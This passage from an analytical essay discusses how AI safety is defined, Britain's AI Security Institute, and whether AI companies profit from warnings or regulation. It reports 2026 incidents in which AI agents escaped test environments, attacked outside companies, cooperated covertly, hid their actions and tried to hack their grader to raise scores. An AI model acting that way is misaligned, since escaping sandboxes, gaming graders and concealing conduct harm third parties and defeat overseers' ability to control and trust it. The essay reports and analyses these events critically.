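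Deepak P. also claims that talk of AI safety had already begun to change the law. He finds that "safety" in the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly meant the safety of people and appeared next to health and fundamental rights. By December 2023, he writes, the wording treated safety as a property of the AI, and the safety of people had arguably "taken a backseat".

His evidence for the later wording is one sentence from a European Parliament press release, which described a deal to ensure that AI in Europe "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy". A press release is poor evidence of what a long law requires, and this sentence also mentions fundamental rights immediately after safety, much as the draft did.

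The Act that the EU adopted in 2024, after Deepak P. wrote, mostly does not bear out his argument. It treats recruitment software as high-risk, as the 2021 draft did. Unlike the draft, it also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them (Article 86). On paper, the rejected applicant therefore gained the remedy he feared she would lose. Lawmakers also added rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, the part of the Act closest to the safety agenda, but they did not remove the protections against discrimination to make room for them.

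### Any harm, or only catastrophe

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare two definitions of the field. Under the "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems. Under the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. They think many safety researchers would agree with the broad definition if asked, but often speak and act as if the narrow one were true. For example, on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, the main reason given for the site's existence is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Such quotations are evidence that some influential people use the narrow definition, but not of how common this is.

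If funders and officials adopt the narrow definition of safety, researchers who study bias, privacy, misinformation, wages or pollution lose priority for grants and a place in government consultations on AI safety. They can qualify only by arguing that their results will also help with future catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two teams could run similar experiments on an existing model, and only the team that presented its results as a lesson about future systems would count as doing safety research. The researchers most likely to present their work that way already accept the narrow definition, so a funder could exclude others without intending to.

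The broad definition also leaves out some research. Some researchers study whether those who hold power through AI hold it legitimately, or what justice requires for people whom AI has already harmed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place much of this work outside AI safety because its main aim is not to reduce harm. They make a similar point about algorithmic recourse, the study of how to help people understand and challenge automated decisions. The field would therefore cover the bias against Deepak P.'s applicant, but it might not cover how to give her the explanation she needs.

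Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad definition for two reasons. First, it keeps together problems with a common cause, such as hate speech and bomb-making instructions, both of which a language model produces because of what was in its training text. Second, it should prevent more harm, because a field that ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent will do better than one that rules some out in advance. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same venues and AI companies to stop running separate ethics and safety teams.

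They also consider the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophe. They reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, although they suspect it wouldn't.

The reply assumes that funders can judge how much harm a project will prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A committee that likes measurable results would tend to choose a study of biased hiring over preparation for something that has never happened, even if the preparation would prevent more harm. In that case, a budget reserved for catastrophic risks would correct for that preference, and the narrow definition would prevent more harm than the broad one.

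### The case for a narrow field

Specialisation is another argument for narrowness, because an institute responsible for both biological risks and hiring discrimination might handle neither well. Testing whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen takes biologists and secure facilities, while finding out whether a hiring program discriminates takes statisticians, employment lawyers and the cooperation of employers.

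Some catastrophic risks are also neglected. Silva found only 28 papers on the topics most closely tied to catastrophe. Even if that count is too low, a researcher working on those topics would have far fewer colleagues than one working on AI ethics.

A narrow field can also have clearer goals. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint among engineers that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes in a model's design or training. They call this the "scoping argument". It is easier for an institute to check whether it has stopped a model from giving instructions for nerve gas than to know when AI has become just. But the argument doesn't always favour work on catastrophe. Anyone with the data can calculate how often a hiring program rejects equally qualified men and women, whereas nobody can measure the probability of losing control of a future model as precisely.

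Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, would widen the field much further. They cite research which found that advertisements for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, and that those for image-making jobs fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. They argue that harm to people's livelihoods may be the greatest immediate risk from AI. Their proposed remedies include support for workers who lose their jobs and collective licences that would pay artists when developers train AI on their work.

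Red-teaming can't provide either remedy. A defender of the narrow field could reasonably answer that governments have labour ministries and copyright courts, and that people who test models know little about wages. A nuclear safety inspector can ignore electricity prices without narrowing energy policy, because another official deals with prices. A narrow AI safety institute is also harmless if somebody else has the job of dealing with the remaining harms and the power to do it, but the narrow focus does damage when officials treat AI safety as the whole of AI policy.

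The narrow definition may also hurt the people who favour it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn in their review of the field, *AI Safety for Everyone*, that equating AI safety with existential risk may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons. It may also lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general, including those that would protect them from ordinary failures.

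### What the papers are about

For that review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic research in November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 more by following the references from 11 influential ones. After screening, they sorted the remaining 383 into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noisy data and unusual inputs, which make systems unreliable. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than its reputation suggests and continues the long tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation.

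The search terms account for some of this breadth. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so the search brings in work on mislabelled data by researchers who may have little contact with the people who advise governments on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints and all the forums where researchers concerned with existential risk do much of their writing. Their review is good evidence that extinction doesn't dominate peer-reviewed safety research. But the field it describes covers a broad range of technical problems and a narrow range of social ones, and none of the eight types of risk is discrimination.

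In March 2026, the same researchers published a larger mapping at Carnegie Mellon University that compares safety with ethics directly. It covers 3,550 papers up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers are the 383 from the earlier review and 1,397 more from 35 laboratories and other groups and from individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to find words and topics that occur together, and used the results to list 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories.

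| | Mainly in ethics papers | Mainly in safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Unequal environmental damage; management of workers by algorithm; data collection without consent; no way to challenge a decision | Tampering with an agent's reward signal; collusion between agents; systems that improve themselves; stated reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer | Opaque systems; unreliable benchmarks; weak governance; malicious use |
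| Methods | Involving affected people in design; finding and reducing bias | Monitoring a model's written reasoning; tracing circuits inside a network | Learning human preferences; defending against attacks; auditing and risk assessment |

The gap in methods does the most to narrow what counts as a problem. Ethics researchers often ask the people a system affects to help design or judge it, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this almost completely absent from the safety papers. Methods for reducing bias were also lacking. A government advised only by these safety researchers would hear from people who know a great deal about models but seldom ask those affected, such as rejected applicants, what went wrong.

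The selection of papers probably exaggerates the difference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh dropped safety papers that concerned a single application, such as electrical grids, but kept everything from the ethics conferences. A study of one hospital's software could therefore count as ethics but not as safety. No second person read the papers independently to check the categories.

A difference between two fields also can't show that either has narrowed, because narrowing is a change over time. The only trend in the mapping is that safety abstracts increasingly resemble ethics abstracts, which is a move in the opposite direction.

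Roytburg and Miller found that a high share of collaborations stayed within each field, and that only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by five or fewer co-authorships. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure rose to 21.5 per cent. They also stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, and take this as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 53 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

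Neither study covers funding, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it may be one of the main causes of hostility between the fields. A funder can narrow a subject more directly than a conference can, by reserving money for risks from advanced AI or by paying to train students in one kind of work. To measure this, somebody would have to compare successful and unsuccessful applicants for the same grants or training places and see whether the successful ones were more likely to change subject.

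### Britain's summit and its institute

Britain's institute shows how a government body's remit can change. It grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which concentrated on existential risk. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published a letter of protest to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) quotes their complaint that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". The Trades Union Congress helped coordinate the letter, and Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* lists Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the signatories.

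They objected to the emphasis on speculative risks and to the guest list. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Sunak's representative, Matt Clifford, had announced that only 100 people would attend because the venue was small. The size of the venue doesn't explain how the organisers chose those 100. ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* makes a related objection, that a government presenting itself as a leader on AI safety was allowing more and more AI surveillance of its own people.

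The institute's original purpose was broader than the summit's agenda. The government's founding paper mentioned "harms to people" and the danger that AI could concentrate unaccountable power, though Deepak P. found almost no practical steps to address either. In January 2025 the institute shared the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence with sections on bias, jobs, privacy and the environment as well as loss of control. Its reviewers included 19 civil society bodies, among them Mozilla's foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The list included no trade union. The report's contents don't support Roytburg and Miller's use of it as an example of safety experts largely neglecting bias.

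A month later, on 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its staff were scientists and "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. Ten days later, Kyle wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on matters such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025).

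Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from its own institute's scope. He said the government had earlier committed to tackling such harms through that institute.

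### The safety agenda or a change in politics

These two accounts imply different causes. If Kyle was right that bias had never been central, the narrowing happened in 2023, when Sunak's government built its main AI body around testing frontier models. Much of the blame would then belong to the safety agenda, and the new name only made the earlier choice explicit. If Birtwistle was right, the important change came in 2025, under a Labour government elected the year before.

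Kyle gave political reasons for the change in 2025, citing national security, crime, growth and public expectations. He didn't argue that extinction mattered more than discrimination. By pairing bias with freedom of speech, he presented both as matters for politicians rather than scientists. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* interpreted the change as a hint that Britain, like the United States, would rely on lightly regulated innovation for growth. A government with these priorities might well have removed bias from the remit of an AI ethics institute too, or closed the institute.

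The safety agenda probably made the cut easier, because an institute whose staff mostly tested models for dangerous capabilities could lose its responsibility for bias without much reorganising. If half its staff had been investigating discrimination, ministers would have had to dismiss or move them, and more people would have objected. Staff numbers for each subject before and after February 2025 would show how much the institute gave up. Some work on wider social effects has continued. The AI Security Institute's website features a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people.

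Official language has partly changed back. In September 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, the government praised Britain's leadership on "AI safety and security" in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), from October, concern cyber defence, incidents involving autonomous agents and the risk that AI systems will escape human oversight. Safety researchers have worried about that last risk for decades, so dropping the word "safety" did not push their main concern out of government. Geoff Mulgan thinks the institute's basic approach has always been too narrow. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) writes that testing models is important but covers "only a tiny fraction" of the risks from AI.

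The institute's narrow remit would matter less if another body dealt with the problems it leaves out. In February 2025 Kyle told Parliament that his department was handling bias and discrimination elsewhere, and gave the fairness innovation challenge as an example (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The challenge is a grant competition, so it can fund better hiring software but can't investigate a complaint about software an employer already uses. Mulgan notes that Kyle's former department has since closed. Another ministry may have taken over its work on bias, but a rejected job applicant who wanted to complain would have to find out which one.

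## Does industry profit from warnings about AI?

It is convenient for companies that sell hiring software when a safety institute ignores it. Some critics go further and argue that AI companies profit from warnings of catastrophe. A warning may work as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful. It may also persuade governments to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which would be a form of regulatory capture.

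These mechanisms need separate evidence, because a warning can work as advertising without any change in the law, and a law can protect a company whose customers never heard the warning. The same warning could also help a company as advertising but hurt it through the law, if frightened voters demanded a ban on the product.

### Danger as a sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics base their objections on a company's own claims about its product, and pass those claims on to people who would have distrusted them in an advertisement. Someone who warns that an app can control how people vote, for example, has accepted the app maker's account of how well the app works. Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists, before ChatGPT existed.

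Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply a similar idea to extinction in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) summarises their view that talk of existential risk is a scam, because AI is only an elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents facts and citations. If they are right, anyone who warns about extinction is crediting a company's product with an ability it doesn't have.

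The British writer Richard Seymour applied the term to the industry's own staff in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who say their product could wipe out humanity are also claiming that their work matters more than anyone else's and deserves unprecedented investment. On X he had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game, as Phillips records, but in the essay he accepts that the people giving the warnings believe them. In his account, the fear justifies the business because if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will. He notes that such fears helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. This argument is stronger than the one he posted on X because it doesn't depend on a conspiracy.

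In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) writes that warnings about AI can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. He complains that journalists treat employees of AI companies as the best judges of the danger because they make the product. This is a good reason to question the employees' estimates, but it doesn't show that those estimates are too high. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic writes that overstated claims have encouraged people to use AI in war and health care before it is ready.

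In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He means to show how absurd such announcements are, but the comparison also shows why they would make odd advertising, since a risk of fire doesn't make a truck more appealing. A warning helps sales only if the danger is evidence of something the buyer wants, as when a carmaker says that its engine is too powerful for ordinary drivers.

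The danger impresses some people more than others. A hospital that needs software to transcribe consultations has no use for a system that could overthrow governments, and good reason to avoid one that ignores instructions. Investors may care more about the size of the possible market. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion. An investor who finds that figure plausible has to believe that AI will be able to do a very large share of human work, and that belief also makes a loss of control more frightening.

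Recruits are a third audience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many employees joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. By his account, then, a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire. But the benefit he describes comes from good practices, which a company could adopt without warning that AI might kill people.

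In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that any safety controversy or incident "could prove significantly damaging to our business" (quoted in Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). This is weak evidence of what executives expect, because companies list almost every conceivable misfortune in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that danger is simply good for sales.

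Neither side has measured how warnings affect AI companies' profits. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused the rise in investment, and a company's growth after a warning doesn't show that the warning helped. Researchers could show business customers the same product description with and without a warning and compare what they would pay. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could also check how the share price moves when its executives talk about catastrophe.

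### Who gives the warnings, and since when

Alexander considers the stories about corporate plots "clearly false". He first points to experts who have nothing to sell. Most of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey were academics without a company affiliation, and 72 per cent of respondents wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Yoshua Bengio had never worked for a major AI company when he turned to campaigning, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

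Phillips also cites people from outside computer science, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a systemic risk to banks. Bailey's concern is not extinction, but Phillips argues that a person can doubt AI will cause extinction and still consider advanced AI far more dangerous than the critics of hype do.

The survey is good evidence that concern is common outside the companies. It is weaker evidence that academics reached their views independently of the industry, since they read the same papers and hear the same executives. They may also gain status and grants when their subject seems momentous. Alexander claims that company employees are no more alarmed than outsiders, but a pooled figure can't establish this because it doesn't compare the two groups' answers.

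People who gave up money are more persuasive. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic. Someone who gives up that much money to criticise a company is unlikely to be advertising for it, though the company may still benefit if the public concludes that its products are powerful.

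Alexander's other main argument is that executives held these fears before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Dario Amodei had no job in technology but was already debating the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

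This refutes the claim that Amodei invented the danger to sell Anthropic's products, but not the charge Seymour makes in his essay, where he assumes that the fear is sincere. People who thought in 2013 that AI would become immensely powerful had more reason than others to found AI companies later. We would therefore expect an AI executive to have feared superintelligence early on, whether or not talking about it now attracts investors.

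People can benefit from beliefs they sincerely hold. Karpf (2026) grants in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is very concerned, but observes that he is "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Amodei would presumably reply that a company with less money would have less influence over how others build AI.

Alexander also thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and a bill announced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar gives him some support. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules. A company would not gain from warnings that got its product banned. But executives may have judged a ban unlikely, and a small risk of one might be worth taking for a large increase in investment.

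### The break-ins of 2026

By the time Seymour and Alexander were writing, the argument no longer depended only on predictions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a closed test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents also targeted Modal Labs and were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Phillips, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and had told them not to use the web, but they cooperated and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had reached outside networks during tests.

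*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

These events refute the claim that companies made the danger up, because the attacks had outside victims and several competing developers reported similar behaviour. The events are also hard to reconcile with the description of AI as autocomplete. The underlying program may well do nothing more than continue text, but with the right tools it can evidently work with copies of itself to break into a company.

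Seymour argues more carefully that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He says that when researchers speak of its "goal", they are describing a regular result of how engineers built it, and he accuses the doomsayers of treating that description as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on. The break-ins don't settle what goes on inside a model, but it made little difference to Hugging Face whether the agents wanted a higher score or only behaved as if they did. The behaviour also shows how the further goals that Seymour doubts could arise, since agents trained to score well used hacking and concealment to do so, though nobody had asked for either.

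An attack that did minimal damage is far from extinction, so Amodei uses a forecast to connect the two. He worries that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 break-ins happened, but the forecast could be exaggerated, because Amodei's company sells such systems. It is also precise enough to check. If models improve as fast as he expects and no swarm comes close to this by the autumn of 2027, he will have overestimated the danger, unless better safeguards are the reason.

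Phillips compares the sceptics with people who take the wrong lesson from the boy who cried wolf. Warnings about the millennium bug, nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider all came to nothing, but in the fable a wolf does eventually come. He wants people to examine the evidence for each danger, even when somebody profits from the alarm. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) concludes that governments should regulate aggressively. Both write for the American left, where the idea of criti-hype is most popular.

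OpenAI's response does not fit the marketing theory well. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced the company to pause training. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That is OpenAI's own description, but a firm that only wanted its product to sound dangerous would have no need to pause its development.

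### How a safety rule can protect large companies

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter rules on AI would probably entrench Anthropic and might even amount to regulatory capture. To show capture, a critic has to compare the rule with the one officials would have written if they had served only the public. A company's influence over the rule is not enough, because a chemical company may advise a government on a rule that prevents explosions, and may gain from it because its plants are already safe.

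In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe people who support the same rule from opposite motives. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed legal shops. The two groups didn't have to meet or agree on anything. A safety campaigner might likewise support compulsory testing because it could catch a dangerous model, while a large AI company might support it because the company already runs the tests and its rivals don't.

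The effect on those rivals is the same whatever the motive. Alexander's evidence that executives are sincere therefore counts against the charge of bad faith, but not against the charge that the rules they favour would entrench their companies.

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models and file reports, at a fixed cost of $5 million a year. Compliance would take 0.025 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion, and 25 per cent at a company with revenue of $20 million. The smaller company's share is a thousand times larger and exceeds most firms' profit margins.

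Legislators can prevent much of this with a size threshold. The table shows the same invented cost with and without an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost without exemption | Cost with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

The exemption spares small companies, but those just above the threshold still pay 40 times as large a share of revenue as the biggest company. Even so, few firms fail because of a cost of 1 per cent of revenue. Some might avoid growing past $500 million in revenue to stay exempt, though the gain from growth would usually exceed the $5 million cost.

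Revenue can also be a misleading measure in this industry. A start-up with $20 million in sales may have raised $2 billion from investors, and a $5 million cost is only 0.25 per cent of that. The cost also varies, because a developer that already tests its models has little more to pay. A rule can therefore give a company an advantage by costing its competitors more, even when they are all large.

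### Licences and state laws

The best-known proposal for a barrier came in May 2023, when Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, also called for licences that month. A licence is a much stronger barrier than a duty to file reports, because a company without one can't operate at all. Officials with little experience might also rely on existing developers to define what makes a developer safe.

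Altman said at the time that he didn't want the rules to burden small companies or open-source projects. Congress passed no licensing law. By May 2025 he had changed his mind and told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. If OpenAI had wanted licences in order to shut out competitors, it abandoned that plan as competition was growing. A cynic could reply that endorsing a law carries little risk when nobody expects it to pass.

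California provided a better test, since legislators there wrote detailed bills and companies had to take sides. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, even though it largely exempted start-ups but not wealthy challengers, and a company that wanted a barrier against such challengers should have welcomed it.

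Anthropic objected to SB 1047 in July 2024, but after legislators made several of the changes it asked for, Amodei wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics simplify this position. Lansing, for example, writes that the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53, the "far weaker" law that took effect in 2026. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

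Anthropic thus liked these bills better as they became less demanding, which is nearly the opposite of using regulation to build a barrier to competitors. We would expect this from a company that prefers light regulation, but also from one that sincerely thought the first version of SB 1047 was badly designed, so the sequence is weak evidence of motive.

Lobbying against safety rules is even harder to reconcile with a simple capture story, in which large companies frighten the public and then ask for strict laws. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that leading AI companies spent at least $55.7 million on political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to opposing sides. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were early backers of Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict state laws on AI.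 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports safety rules.

If strict rules protected all the leading companies, those companies would have no reason to fund opposing sides. The split is compatible with the narrower charge that a rule might favour Anthropic over OpenAI. Anthropic's prospectus, however, warns investors that the rules the company supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors", and that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than less open rivals.

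### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill among members of Congress. Under the bill, as Wilkins describes it, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An independent evaluator who found such a threat would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce. Officials there would decide whether to go to court, and a federal judge would decide whether to block the model.

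Opponents of regulation had accused Anthropic of wanting rules so strict that only a few companies could survive them, but the main criticism of its draft bill was that it was too weak. Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes the risk of extinction seriously, argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that officials need to be able to stop a dangerous model at once and debate it afterwards. He objects that the evaluator, whom the developer would probably choose, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He concludes that Anthropic appears to have put its business interests first.

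Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino says that the company took the thresholds directly from California law, and that courts need a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused. He concedes that the draft needs work, including the part that would override some state laws. The draft would let states legislate on children's safety and whistleblowers, and would preserve developers' liability under state common law.

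The provision on state laws matters most for the question of capture. A weak federal law can serve an industry by replacing stronger state laws or preventing states from passing them. Every developer benefits, and no rival has to go out of business. Since the draft used California's thresholds, it would harm the public mainly by blocking stronger laws that states might have passed later. This is a serious objection to the draft, but it is different from the charge that Anthropic is using fear to crush its competitors.

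### When competitors agree to slow down

Companies can also limit competition by agreement, without keeping new firms out. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. A day earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", should set the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

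In September, Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his calls for regulation have led people to accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture.

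Competition lawyers worry about agreements between AI developers to cut spending because the developers can profit even when the public loses. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with each other. If they agree to halve this spending and neither loses customers, each saves $5 billion a year. The public also gains if the agreement prevents a disaster, but loses if it only delays better and cheaper products. The companies save the same amount in both cases, so we can't tell from their profit whether the agreement helped the public.

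A joint pause by AI labs might violate American antitrust law. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause closely resembles one. Even a court willing to hear a justification might not accept safety as one. The Supreme Court rejected that defense when an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

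Felstead compares several versions of a pause that would begin when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decided for itself whether to stop, the legal risk would be small, but rivals could carry on. A formal agreement with inspections and penalties would work better, but it would also give a prosecutor clear proof that competitors had agreed to restrict supply. A company that lost in court would owe three times the damages. In his earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead argued that fear of such cases may deter companies from useful cooperation on safety.

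Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but his preferred remedy would address much of the companies' concern. If Congress required developers to stop at specified thresholds, companies would be obeying the law and wouldn't need a private agreement. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI don't write.

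Who gains from a slowdown depends partly on its design. A limit on how fast each company may improve its models would keep the companies in their current order, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A fixed ceiling on capability would instead erode the leader's advantage, because the companies behind it could catch up until they all reached the ceiling.

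The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 are closer to a ceiling. Constantin reports that, under their scheme, developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and could pass each threshold only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

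A ceiling would benefit a company that has fallen behind, while a speed limit would benefit the leader. That isn't enough to infer bad faith, since both proposals would restrict the companies making them. Altman and Brockman also write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But officials shouldn't let either company choose between the two designs.

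So far the warnings have produced more self-regulation than barriers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Similarly, Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of his evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because those supervisors have influence only when the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

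A voluntary accord costs a small rival nothing, so it is not a barrier to competition. It would still benefit the industry and harm the public if it led Congress to decide that a law was unnecessary. However, Trump opposed regulation before he signed, and might well have rejected a law even if there had been no accord.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. They compete with companies that keep their weights private and charge for access. A safety rule can put open-weight developers at a disadvantage even if complying with it appears to cost very little.

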